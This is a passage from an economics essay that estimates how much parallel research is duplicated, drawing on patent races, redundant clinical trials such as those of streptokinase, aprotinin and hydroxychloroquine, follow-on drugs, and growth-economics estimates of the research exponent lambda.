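Two thirds of the losers in these races still received patents, though narrower ones. The other third abandoned their applications, compared with about 12 percent of the winners. Among rivals who filed within six months of each other, the winners went on to do 14 percent more related research than the losers.

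If every race has two entrants, 100 patents include 90 without a rival and 5 pairs, or 95 inventions in total. Under the singleton rule, λ is 90/95, or 0.95. If the third of losers who abandoned their applications had completely repeated the winner's work, and the rest had made something different, λ would be 0.98. In computers, counting every race as a complete repeat gives 0.91.

These estimates have errors in both directions. Applicants often begin with broad claims that they expect to narrow, so an overlap in one claim may reflect broad drafting more than duplicated work. But the estimates omit teams that gave up before applying, and Thompson and Kuhn also had to leave out applications that drew on an earlier foreign or American filing.

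### Reinvention over a decade

Clancy estimates that up to 8 percent of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade. In a study of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners cited about 14 percent as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017 for lack of novelty. Many of those applicants changed their claims and got a patent anyway, so Clancy estimates how often such a rejection ended the application. In another sample, examiners rejected 56 percent of applications for lack of novelty at some point, and 32 percent of all applications never became patents. If every failure were due to lack of novelty, 32/56, or 57 percent, of these rejections would have ended the application, and 57 percent of 14 percent is 8 percent.

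Clancy's arithmetic is right, but 8 percent is not quite the upper bound he calls it. A patent that examiners cited against two applications had two chances to defeat an application, and if each chance was 57 percent, the chance of at least one defeat was 82 percent. The ten-year window also starts late for older patents, covering one issued in 1999 only from its ninth year. Clancy notes that inventors who search the records and drop their idea never appear in the data. The true figure could also be lower, because many applications fail for other reasons, such as obviousness, and some applicants were imitators. The 8 percent figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

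If about 5 patents in 100 led a race during their first 18 months, as Thompson and Kuhn's result suggests, that is more than 3 per 100 per year. The 14 percent over the later decade is 1.4 per 100 per year. Repeats thus seem to cluster around the original invention, as they would if several teams were working on the same thing at once, though publication probably accounts for part of the decline.

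Under a change in the law, the Patent Office has published most applications filed since late 2000 after 18 months, instead of waiting until it grants the patent. Clancy reports a study that found 5 to 15 percent fewer later applications with claims that conflicted with pending ones after the change. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) found less overlap between highly similar patents and about 6 percent fewer abandoned or rejected applications. Earlier publication therefore prevented some duplication, but most of it continued, either because the second team had started too soon to benefit or because nobody there searched the records.

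### Lawsuits without copying

Someone who independently invents a patented product infringes the patent just as a copyist does, so infringement alone doesn't show copying. Cotropia and Lemley (2009), in *Copying in Patent Law*, used court records to try to find out whether infringers are mostly copyists. Only 21 of 193 complaints (10.9 percent) alleged copying. Of 1,871 published decisions, 129 mentioned such an allegation, and courts found copying in 33 (1.8 percent of all the decisions). In computing and software, courts found copying in less than 1 percent of cases. Drug and chemical cases produced two thirds of the findings of copying.

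Plaintiffs did not have to prove copying, so a defendant who was not accused of it did not necessarily work independently. The plaintiff may have had no evidence when the suit began, or an engineer may have picked up the idea from a product or a new colleague. But proof of copying can increase damages and help show that the invention was not obvious, so plaintiffs had good reasons to allege it when they could. Most defendants outside the drug industry therefore probably did not copy deliberately.

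That conclusion concerns how the overlaps arose, not how common they are. Cohen and Ishii quote an estimate of 19 infringement suits per thousand patents. If nine tenths of those suits involved no allegation of copying, there were about 17 such suits per thousand patents. That rate doesn't measure how often inventions are repeated, because most reinventions never reach court and a defendant may infringe a broad claim with a quite different product.

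### Competitors in the same room

Independent inventors may still have learned from the same people. Kang and Bekkers (2022) tested this in *The determinants of parallel invention* by studying engineers who write mobile phone network standards. Competing firms send engineers to meetings about every two months, then race to patent whatever the next standard will require. Kang and Bekkers matched attendance lists from 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010 with the firms' US patent applications.

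Kang and Bekkers first used a language model to score how similar the claims were in 63.6 million pairs of applications. Identical claims would score 1, and the average was 0.61. Pairs filed after the same meeting scored 0.001 higher, and pairs whose inventors had both attended it scored 0.018 higher, about a fifth of a standard deviation. These are increases in an average score, although Kang and Bekkers describe them as increases in the likelihood of a similar invention.

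Their other test is easier to interpret. Among 12.9 million pairs of applications, examiners had used one as grounds for rejecting the other in about one pair in 10,000. The rate was higher by about one in 10,000 for pairs filed after the same meeting, and by one or two in 10,000 for pairs whose inventors attended the same meeting. Shared meetings were thus associated with at least a doubling of a very low rate. The meetings may not have caused the increase, since engineers who attend the same working group are probably already working on the same problems.

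If the effect is real, communication can cause duplication as well as prevent it. Hearing about an unsolved problem and how competitors are thinking about it steers people toward the same solution, as the conference talks in Kingston's files seem to have done.

### Lemley, his critics and Potter's count

All these rates are far below the one Lemley described in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He wrote that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies showed that "almost all of them are invented simultaneously or nearly simultaneously" by independent teams. The working paper adds that inventions made by only one team often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Written Description (2011), a law blog, lists penicillin and the photocopier among his exceptions. Lemley concluded that if patents are supposed to reward only what others could not have invented, the government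 should issue very few.

John Howells and Ron Katznelson's 2011 critique of Lemley disputed his account of the light bulb, among other cases. Lemley had written that Thomas Edison found a better filament, made from bamboo, for a lamp that William Sawyer and Albon Man had developed. Howells and Katznelson instead credited Edison with a thin carbon filament of high resistance, which made it affordable to light many lamps from one supply. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained that their paper was full of insults. The blog post *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) argues more generally that Lemley is wrong to treat simultaneous inventors as having made the same invention.

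The critics are right that Edison's light bulb patent claimed high resistance, while Sawyer and Man's lamps had low resistance. But Edison was not necessarily indispensable, since others were trying to make a practical lamp and Joseph Swan succeeded in Britain at about the same time. The "almost all" claim has the same weakness as Merton's conclusion, because lists of multiples leave out inventions made only once.

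Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, avoided that problem by choosing the inventions before looking for rivals. He searched the histories of about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, all taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 (55 percent). For 72 (38 percent), at least two inventors succeeded or came close. Lemley was right that multiples are common among famous inventions, but "almost all" is an exaggeration even for these.

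Potter's wider category includes failed attempts and mere descriptions if the idea could plausibly have worked. Wilhelm Ostwald's failure to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts counts, because Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later succeeded that way. So does Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent on a transistor, although he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time. Potter left out work he thought was derivative, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber, which he developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter admits that many of these decisions were judgment calls.

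### From less than one percent to more than half

| Source | What counts as a repeat | Share of inventions or patents |
|---|---|---|
| Clancy, corrected | Interference decided in 1998–2014 | 0.08% |
| Cohen and Ishii | Interference begun in 1988–1994 | 0.6% |
| Clancy | A later application fails, over ten years | about 8% |
| Thompson and Kuhn | An examiner finds an overlapping claim within 18 months | 10–11% |
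| Potter | Another inventor succeeds or nearly does, at any time | 38% |
| Potter | Also failed attempts and workable descriptions | 55% |

The rate rises more than a hundredfold from the top of the table to the middle, mainly because recording an overlapping claim costs nothing, while an interference required someone to pay for a legal dispute. From the middle to the bottom, the inventions become more important and the time limit disappears. Importance seems to matter, because the study behind Clancy's 14 percent also found that examiners cited valuable patents against later applicants more often. But historians write about failed rivals only when the invention is famous, so part of Potter's high rate may come from better records.

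His count sets no limit on the time between rival inventors, so it is hard to turn into a λ. If 72 of the 190 inventions had a second inventor close behind, the singleton share gives a λ of 0.62. But some of the rivals were decades apart. Samuel Morse began work on the telegraph in 1832, apparently unaware of designs from 1804 onward, and without him the wait for another inventor might have been long. In such cases the rule overstates the loss from adding researchers, so λ for major inventions may well be higher than 0.62. Counting rivals who gave up without leaving a record would lower it.

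Potter's most useful finding for λ may be that the share of multiples hardly changed overall between 1800 and 1970, although it varied a lot from decade to decade. Research effort rose about fivefold between 1930 and 1970. In Price's apple model, that increase would have raised the share of multiples from 38 percent to more than 95 percent. As with scooped scientists, new opportunities seem to have grown about as fast as the number of people looking for them.

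Weighting by value lowers the estimate of λ for patents as a whole. If major inventions account for half of the value and have a λ of 0.62, while ordinary patents have a λ of 0.95, the weighted λ is about 0.8. Doubling the number of inventors would then multiply the value of their output by about 1.7.

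## Repeated experiments and drug trials, 1992 to 2025

Counts of papers and patents mostly record successes that two teams reached at about the same time. They miss experiments repeated because the first result was unpublished, unknown or ignored. Medicine has the best records of such repetition. Many trials test the same treatment and measure the same outcome, so a statistician can work out when the answer became clear.

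### Trials that went on after the answer was in

Cumulative meta-analysis pools the results of similar trials and updates the combined estimate with each new trial. Joseph Lau and colleagues applied it in 1992 to 15 treatments for heart attacks, including streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots. *Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) reports that by 1973 eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that streptokinase cut the odds of death by 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 41 percent). Researchers ran 25 more trials through 1988, with another 34,542 patients, and the estimate hardly changed. If half of those patients were in control groups, about 17,000 people went without the drug.

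Dean Fergusson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2005 for aprotinin, which reduces bleeding during heart surgery. Based on the first trial, in 1987, which had 22 patients, the drug cut the odds of needing a transfusion by an estimated 97 percent. By June 1992, after twelve trials with about 2,500 patients, the estimate was 75 percent. Surgeons ran about fifty more trials over the next ten years, and with more than 8,000 patients in total, the estimate was 66 percent.

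Clarke and colleagues found 50 reports containing more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses, but they were collecting examples, not estimating how common needless trials are. Lund, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies*, found 34 studies that tried to measure redundancy in health research. They concluded that it is common, but each of the 34 studies used its own definition, so medicine has no overall figure to compare with the 2.9 percent scoop rate for protein structures.

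One cause of redundant trials is ignorance of earlier work. Karen Robinson's 2009 thesis showed that trial reports cite only a small fraction of the similar trials before them, or none. Another cause is incentives. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, which covers heart-attack trials in mainland China, points out that hospitals there consider publications when deciding whether to promote doctors. Very few of the redundant trials it identified cited a systematic review or a treatment guideline.

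### What one more trial can add

It is harder to say how many of the later trials were a waste. In 1973 the benefit of streptokinase could have been as small as 8 percent or as large as 41 percent, and the difference matters because the drug can cause dangerous bleeding. Halving the width of that range would have taken four times as many patients, or about 7,300 more. If the estimate had stayed at 26 percent, the range would then have been about 17 to 34 percent. By that standard, about a fifth of the later patients were needed.

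A pooled result can also be wrong. *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time* notes that Lau's analysis made two very large streptokinase trials look unnecessary, but that significant results in other meta-analyses have disappeared once large, well-designed trials reported. Repeated testing is part of the reason. If a drug does nothing and statisticians test the accumulating data at the usual 5 percent threshold after each of ten equal-sized trials, they have about a 19 percent chance of declaring at some point that it works. Clarke and colleagues note, from an analysis of 85,000 meta-analyses, that early trials also tend to overstate effects. They cite another study in which estimates took a median of four trials to come within 10 percent of the final figure, though nobody could tell in advance which estimates would hold.

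A large trial called BART found that patients on aprotinin were about 50 percent more likely to die than patients on the alternative drugs, with a confidence interval of 6 to 122 percent. Earlier meta-analyses had shown no extra deaths, or even fewer. *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* accepts that the trials after 1992 were probably unnecessary for measuring blood loss, but not for measuring deaths. However, they were too small to measure deaths. The 64 trials averaged about 125 patients, so if 3 percent of patients die, each group would have about two deaths, and a 50 percent increase would add one more. Similarly, sixteen small trials of steroids for brain injury over 23 years could not show whether the drugs saved lives, and then one very large trial showed that they increased deaths.

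*Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews* defines a trial as wasteful if the new knowledge can't justify the risk to participants, the effort and the money, and that definition fits these cases. Applying it requires judging which outcomes matter and how precise an answer doctors need. Cumulative meta-analysis instead uses the date when the pooled result for one outcome became stable or statistically significant. Counts made this way will include some needed confirmation as waste and miss trials that were too small to answer a question that was still open.

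### Hydroxychloroquine

During the COVID-19 pandemic, most of the repeated trials ran at the same time. Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials*, found 357 registered trials of three treatments, of which 192 tested hydroxychloroquine or its relative chloroquine. In February 2021 the Cochrane network, which publishes systematic reviews, concluded that hydroxychloroquine had little or no effect on deaths and advised against further trials. Only eight of the 192 trials were registered after that. The others started before the review, though some probably started after the evidence had begun to point to the same conclusion.

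Starting many small trials at once doesn't necessarily waste anything. Ten trials of 100 patients carry about as much information as one trial of 1,000 if they use the same methods and all report their results. But 70 percent of the hydroxychloroquine trials had made no results public by October 2022, and about 44 percent had planned for 100 patients or fewer. Across all three treatments, trials that planned for more than 300 patients had almost three times the odds of publication of trials that planned for 100 or fewer. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* found that investigators had discontinued 17.3 percent of the early interventional trials, and blames the lack of any institution to coordinate them.

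This repetition bears more directly on λ than the later streptokinase trials do, because it came from having many teams working at once. Dozens of them started the same trial in the same month, whereas the later streptokinase trials amounted to rediscoveries.

### Drugs in the same class

Drug companies often develop close relatives of one another's drugs. Critics call the later ones "me-too" drugs and see them as copies of a proven success. In *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, DiMasi and Paquette (2004) checked the dates for 72 drug classes whose first member won US approval between 1960 and 1998, and for the 235 follow-on drugs in those classes.

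| First approval in the class | Follow-on drugs already tested in humans | Follow-on drugs already in Phase III, the last stage before approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–89 | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 96% | 67% |

The median time the first drug had the market to itself fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s. DiMasi and Faden (2011) also concluded, in *Competitiveness in Follow-on Drug R&D*, that companies were racing rather than imitating. The industry's trade association partly funded their work. According to Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, an update found that in classes that opened between 2005 and 2011, 90 percent of the later drugs had reached Phase I, the first tests in humans, and 57 percent had reached Phase III when the first drug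 was approved.

The most recent percentages are partly an artifact of the method. DiMasi and Paquette counted follow-on drugs approved through 2003, so a rival to a drug from 1998 had five years to qualify. Since developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, a rival that qualified had almost certainly started before 1998. They argued that few companies would enter so late anyway. This doesn't affect the rise between the 1960s and the late 1980s, because rivals in those classes had at least 14 years to qualify.

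Follow-on drugs only partly repeat earlier ones. The US Food and Drug Administration gave about a third of them a priority rating, which it reserves for drugs that seem to improve on existing treatment. Patients respond differently to drugs in the same class. Price can differ too, and 20 new entrants from the late 1990s cost on average 26 percent less than the most expensive drug in their class. A second drug also gives patients an alternative if the first is withdrawn. Rezulin, the first diabetes drug in its class, reached the US market in 1997, and its maker withdrew it in 2000 because it damaged patients' livers. Avandia, from the same class, had been on the market since 1999.

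Suppose that each follow-on drug is worth a third as much as the first drug in its class. The 72 classes are then worth 72 + 235/3, or about 150 first drugs. Removing any one of the 307 drugs, even the first in its class, loses a third of a first drug, because in a race another company would soon have produced the first drug instead. The marginal drug is worth 0.33 of a first drug and the average one 0.49, which gives a λ of 0.68. If a follow-on drug is worth half as much as the first, λ is 0.81. These figures apply only to classes that attracted a rival, so λ for all new drugs should be higher.

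### Dead ends that nobody reports

Companies can see which of a rival's drugs are approved, but the rival can keep its failed compounds secret. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013; final version 2016) estimated the loss from this secrecy. In its model, two firms begin on the same risky line of research, which has a one in six chance of yielding a drug worth $1.4 billion. The stronger firm takes about 15 months on average to find out whether the line works, and the weaker one about 38. A firm that succeeds takes out a public patent, but one that reaches a dead end says nothing and moves to a safe project worth $87 million, hoping to finish it before its rival starts on it too.

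The rival keeps working on the dead end until it reaches the same result or sees the first firm succeed with the safe project. But silence is also informative, because a firm that had found a drug would have patented it. After 36 months of silence, the weaker firm's estimate of the chance that the line is good has fallen from 17 percent to about 6 percent, and it gives up. It gives up even when the line is good, and in the model this is a second source of loss.

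A hand calculation comes close to the main result of Akcigit and Liu's simulation. Finding out whether a research line works costs $63 million on average, whichever firm does it. Firms that shared their results would pay this once per line, so with one success in six lines, a drug would cost about 6 × $63 million, or $378 million. The simulation gives $382 million. Without sharing, the weaker firm spends 16.1 months on each line and the stronger one 13.8, instead of 10.9 months each. At monthly costs of $1.6 million and $4.1 million, six lines cost about $497 million, and the simulation gives $499 million. Secrecy therefore wastes 23 percent of the money. It also raises the time per drug from 11 firm-years to 14.9, but these figures add the two firms' time together, so patients don't wait four years longer. Counting the value of the drugs as well, the loss is 12 to 13 percent of what the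 two firms could have achieved by cooperating.

Akcigit and Liu calculated this duplication from a model and did not measure it. They chose the model's inputs to match facts such as the average cost of a drug, about $480 million. The amount of repetition follows from their assumptions that two firms work on every line of research and that neither ever reports a failure. They claim in their introduction that most of the cost and time of developing a drug comes from firms repeating each other's failures, but in their model this repetition accounts for less than a quarter of the cost.

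They also fitted the model to clinical trials, where failures often do become public. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how companies reacted to these failures between 1997 and 2014. When a rival's drug used the same technology for the same disease and failed, companies became more than twice as likely to end their own Phase II trials, the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from rivals' failures, they would have spent 3.7 percent more quarters running Phase II trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

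Both estimates concern what happens when failures stay hidden, but Akcigit and Liu's is six times Krieger's. Krieger's is lower mainly because it averages over all projects, many of which probably had no close rival that failed in time to be useful. It also measures waste that disclosure has already prevented. Akcigit and Liu's assumptions better suit laboratory work before any trial begins, because failures at that stage seldom become public.

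### Hidden repeats and λ

Like rediscoveries, hidden repeats lower λ only if their share of effort rises as the field grows. If that share grows in proportion to the field and 23 percent of effort is wasted, 1 percent more effort raises the wasted share to 23.23 percent, and useful output rises by only 0.7 percent. In general, a wasted share w lowers λ by w/(1 − w). The table applies this reduction to the λ of 0.97 that published scoops imply.

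| Effort lost to hidden repeats | λ if the share is constant | λ if the share grows with the field |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (Krieger) | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 23% (Akcigit and Liu) | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The duplicated share of research probably grows, though perhaps not in full proportion. When more firms work on one line of research, more of them repeat the same failures, and drug classes became more crowded as the industry expanded. But new lines also open up. A deduction of about 0.1 seems reasonable for research as a whole, and 0.3 is plausible only where firms usually work in secret and rivals follow the same leads. The loss would be higher still if three or more firms worked on every line.

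Shared records would help most with dead ends, if firms had a reason to report them. Akcigit and Liu propose that when a firm reports a dead end, its rival should pay it. If the safe project would yield a net $10 million, payments of $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger one would be enough to get them to report, and would recover $22 million of lost value. Somebody would need to verify the reports, since a false one would drive a rival off a good line of research. A single owner does not have this problem, for example when a developer has its AI agents write to a common log.

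Records would prevent fewer of the other repeats. The streptokinase results were in print, and the researchers who ran the late hydroxychloroquine trials could have read the Cochrane review. Funders would prevent more of this repetition by refusing to pay for a trial without a review of earlier ones than by setting up another archive. The early hydroxychloroquine trials were on public registers but needed someone to combine them. Drug companies in a race usually know about each other already. Krieger's results even suggest that disclosure attracts competitors, because firms seem more willing to start a risky project when several rivals are testing the same technology and may reveal early whether it fails.

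## The exponent on research effort in growth economics, 1993 to 2021

Growth economists look for crowding by comparing total research effort with total progress instead of counting duplicated work. This comparison includes losses that leave no duplicates, but it also includes the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

### Patents per research dollar

The simplest measure of progress is a count of patents. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2003) compared patents with research spending from 1953 to 2000. After inflation, spending per American grew by 3.7 percent a year, or 5.5-fold over the period, while patents per American grew by 1.7 percent a year, or 2.2-fold. Spending per patent therefore rose 2.5-fold. The population grew by about 1.2 percent a year, so total spending grew by 4.9 percent a year and total patents by 2.9 percent. If nothing else had changed, λ would be 2.9/4.9,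 or 0.59.

That figure depends heavily on the years used. Between 1952 and 1990, the number of US patents granted to American inventors each year showed no trend, although research spending rose several times over. The same calculation for those years gives a λ of about zero. Inventors may also have become more or less likely to apply for patents, and the Patent Office more or less likely to grant them.

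A falling ratio of patents to research spending need not mean that research has become harder. Kortum (1993), in *Equilibrium R&D and the patent-R&D ratio*, examined the ratio in the United States from 1957 to 1989 and treated research spending as something firms choose. Suppose an industry's patents rise with the square root of its spending (λ = 0.5), and growing markets double the value of each patent. Firms will increase spending until the extra spending no longer pays for itself. They will then spend four times as much and get twice as many patents, so patents per dollar will halve even though each research project is as hard as before.

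Economists estimate the exponent from how patents vary with research spending across firms, industries or years, usually with a time trend to account for changes in what there is to discover. Kortum reported estimates from 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling research spending would raise the number of patents by between 7 and 52 percent.

These numbers are probably too low to serve as λ for the whole economy. Spending records are noisy, and a project can take years to produce a patent, so a regression of this year's patents on this year's spending will understate the connection. A firm that spends more may also get better patents instead of more of them. Two other errors push the numbers up. Firms spend more when they see good opportunities, so some of the extra patents would have been cheap anyway. And when a firm beats a rival to an invention, its records include its own gain but not the rival's loss.

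### Jones adds the exponent

The growth theories of the early 1990s mostly left out crowding. In Paul Romer's model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that this did not fit the record of the industrialized economies. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but productivity growth did not rise.

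Jones changed both exponents. A λ below 1 alone cannot explain the record. With β still at 0, even a λ of 0.25 would have made growth about 50 percent faster after a fivefold rise in researchers. A positive β solves the problem because harder ideas can absorb the extra effort. It also changes the theory's main prediction, making the long-run growth rate depend on how fast the number of researchers grows, and ultimately on population growth, instead of on how many researchers there are.

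He did not estimate λ separately. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, who named the loss the "stepping on toes effect", assumed only that λ lies above 0 and is at most 1, and worked out how much the uncertainty matters. They started from regressions that other economists had run of an industry's productivity growth on its research spending. The coefficient is the yearly return on research, and Jones and Williams showed that it should equal

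return = λ × (growth rate of productivity) / (research spending as a share of output)

Suppose an economy spends 2.5 percent of its output on research, which raises productivity by 1.25 percent a year. Raising research by 1 percent costs 0.025 percent of output. It raises the yearly gain in productivity by λ percent of 1.25 percent, or 0.0125λ percent of output. The return is therefore 50 percent a year if λ is 1 and 25 percent if λ is 0.5.

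The formula can also be solved for λ, though Jones and Williams did not use it that way. In the studies they list, returns to an industry's own research range from 17 to 34 percent and average about 28. With the shares assumed above, λ would be between 0.34 and 0.68, and 0.56 on average. But three of the studies also include the benefit to industries that buy the improved products, and their returns range from 71 to 107 percent. Those returns would require a λ between 1.4 and 2.1, which would mean that researchers working at the same time help one another more than they get in one another's way.

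I would not take the high figures at face value, and I am somewhat wary of the low ones too. Industries with good opportunities both spend more on research and grow faster, which inflates the estimated return. Much useful research also never appears in a firm's research budget. If measured research produced only half of the productivity growth, every λ in the last paragraph would double.

None of this matters much for the question Jones and Williams were asking. They found that the regressions understate the full return to society by (1 − λ) times the growth rate of output. If output grows by 3 percent a year and the measured return is 28 percent, the full return is 28 percent when λ is 1 and at most 31 percent when λ is close to 0. Crowding raises the full return above the measured one because each new idea costs more to produce as research expands, which makes existing ideas more valuable.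 In the 1997 draft, they concluded that the best level of research spending was at least four times the actual level. In the published version (Jones and Williams 1998), they put it at two to four times or more.

In their 1999 model of corporate research, Jones and Williams found that companies invest too little in research unless crowding is extremely strong and interest rates are also very high. A government deciding whether to subsidize research therefore needs only a rough estimate of λ, the exponent on research effort.

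### One history, two exponents

As the chip figures showed, steady growth reveals only the ratio of the two exponents. If g_A is the growth rate of technology and g_R is the growth rate of research effort, then

g_A = (λ/β) g_R

Suppose that research effort has grown by 4.5 percent a year for decades and technology by 1.5 percent, a third as fast. A λ of 1 with a β of 3 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.5 both fit this history exactly. If the number of researchers then jumps tenfold overnight and resumes growing by 4.5 percent a year, technology immediately starts growing by 15 percent a year if λ is 1, but by 4.7 percent if λ is 0.5. The table gives the level of technology relative to its level without the jump.

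| Time since the jump | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12% higher | 3% higher |
| 10 years | 62% higher | 27% higher |
| 30 years | 97% higher | 62% higher |
| The long run | 115% higher | 115% higher |

The long-run gain is 10 to the power λ/β, which is 2.15-fold in both economies because they have the same ratio. But the economy with a λ of 0.5 takes thirty years to achieve what the one with a λ of 1 achieves in ten. After ten years, technology is growing by 3.5 percent a year in one economy and 3.3 percent in the other, so a statistician who began collecting data then would have trouble telling them apart.

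More data of the same kind would not help. Taking logarithms of the growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β), gives

log g_A = log δ + λ log R − β log A

which looks like something a regression could estimate. But R and A have both risen smoothly for decades, so a higher λ paired with a higher β fits nearly as well as a lower pair. Only years in which research effort departed sharply from its trend can separate the two. Even those years are useless if effort rose because a new field had opened up, since the opening would have speeded progress anyway.

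Atkeson and Burstein (2011), in *Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy*, found the same division in a broader family of growth models. The effect of a policy that raises research spending depends on how much productivity growth responds immediately, which is the role λ plays here, and on how far today's knowledge helps or hinders later research. With the estimates they considered reasonable, a subsidy of ordinary size raises output only modestly over twenty years.

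λ may also not be constant. Gabrovski's (2017) growth model uses the same Poisson distribution as Price's apple tree, with firms in place of pickers. Duplication worsens when firms multiply faster than ideas, as it does with pickers and apples, so even a perfect estimate of λ from past growth could be too high for a surge in research effort.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known attempt to measure the slowdown is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. They track this measure for computer chips, crop yields, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. Research effort rose nearly everywhere,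 while growth stayed flat or fell.

In their main calculations, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which attributes the whole decline in research productivity to harder ideas. If λ is lower, crowding explains part of it. For chips, where research effort rose 18-fold, research productivity fell 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Because chips improved at a steady pace, the number of researchers, R, grew at roughly the same rate. Dividing progress by R^λ instead of R corrects for crowding and multiplies the yearly decline by λ.

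| λ | Yearly fall in research productivity after allowing for crowding | Time for it to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 10 years | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 5.1% | 14 years | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 20 years | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 41 years | 0.05 |

The finding that ideas get harder to find therefore holds for any λ above zero, but the size of the effect depends on λ. If chip ideas had not become harder to find, 18 times as many researchers would have made chips improve 4.2 times as fast with a λ of 0.5, and a third faster even with a λ of 0.1. Chip improvement did not speed up by either amount. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues get a β of about 3 with a λ of 1, the same 3-to-1 ratio as in the example of the tenfold jump, and their data fit a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.5 equally well.

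Their result also depends on what counts as an idea. The percentage improvement per researcher has fallen, but The Register was wrong to infer that each researcher is 18 times less effective at generating economic value. Doubling the transistors on a modern chip adds far more transistors than doubling the few thousand on a 1971 chip did.

Research productivity can rise instead of fall when economists measure it in patents rather than percentage improvements. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) describes a study of the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose on average, and the percentage rise in patents associated with a 1 percent rise in research stayed flat or increased. The decline found in earlier work appears among publicly traded firms, so part of that evidence may have come from looking only at them.

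This bears on λ as well as β. If crowding were the main reason for slower growth, patents per unit of research should have fallen, since the Patent Office is supposed to refuse the second of two identical inventions. The steady response of patents to research is also hard to reconcile with an apple tree that has a fixed number of apples, where λ falls as more people pick. The study is some evidence that crowding did not get worse while research expanded at its usual pace. The evidence would be stronger if patent standards had not changed so much over the 45 years. Software, for instance, became much easier to patent.

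### Sudden arrivals

Political upheavals have occasionally moved many researchers at once, for reasons unrelated to the state of their field. They are therefore the closest comparison to the tenfold jump, though on a far smaller scale.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, a large share of them to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had specialized in different subjects, so some Americans faced many new competitors and others few. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared these two groups before and after 1992. Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research went on to publish less than the others, were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and were less likely to write a paper of the highest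 impact. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

I think it would be a mistake to infer from this that the marginal mathematician contributes almost nothing and that λ is therefore near zero. The émigrés themselves were very productive, but universities had a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages, and neither grew to make room for the arrivals, so the number of published papers could hardly rise. The migration also left the total number of mathematicians in the world unchanged, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if that number rose.

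Borjas and Doran's follow-up study, *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), is more informative about crowding in the ordinary sense. American mathematicians tended to leave the subjects that received many émigrés. One would expect the opposite if the newcomers had mainly brought techniques that made these subjects more fruitful. Moving also reduces the loss from crowding, since a mathematician who switches to an emptier subject adds more there. λ should therefore be higher for mathematics as a whole than for a single crowded subject.

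The chemists who fled Nazi Germany had the opposite effect. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared American patenting in the fields of chemists who reached the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the comparison fields. Émigrés may have moved into fields that were about to boom in America, so Moser and colleagues also used the earlier fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed, whether or not they came to America, and still found a substantial increase.

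A handful of émigrés apparently added far more than the average chemist, since the 31 percent consists of other people's patents. But the gain came mainly from inventors new to these fields, not from established ones who became more productive. In terms of the equation, the émigrés raised R in their fields, and output rose with it. If the new entrants were about as productive as the incumbents, λ within these fields was not far below 1 over that range. The study does not count the work the entrants would otherwise have done, so the gain to American invention as a whole was probably smaller than 31 percent suggests.

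Émigré mathematicians and chemists entered different labor markets. An American chemical company could profit from a new line of research and hire people to pursue it, but a mathematics department short of money could not. The chemists also brought skills that American inventors could learn and use elsewhere. A single exponent on headcount doesn't account for whether posts, equipment and money grow too, or whether the newcomer knows something the others don't, though the value of an extra researcher seems to depend on both.

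### Large fields

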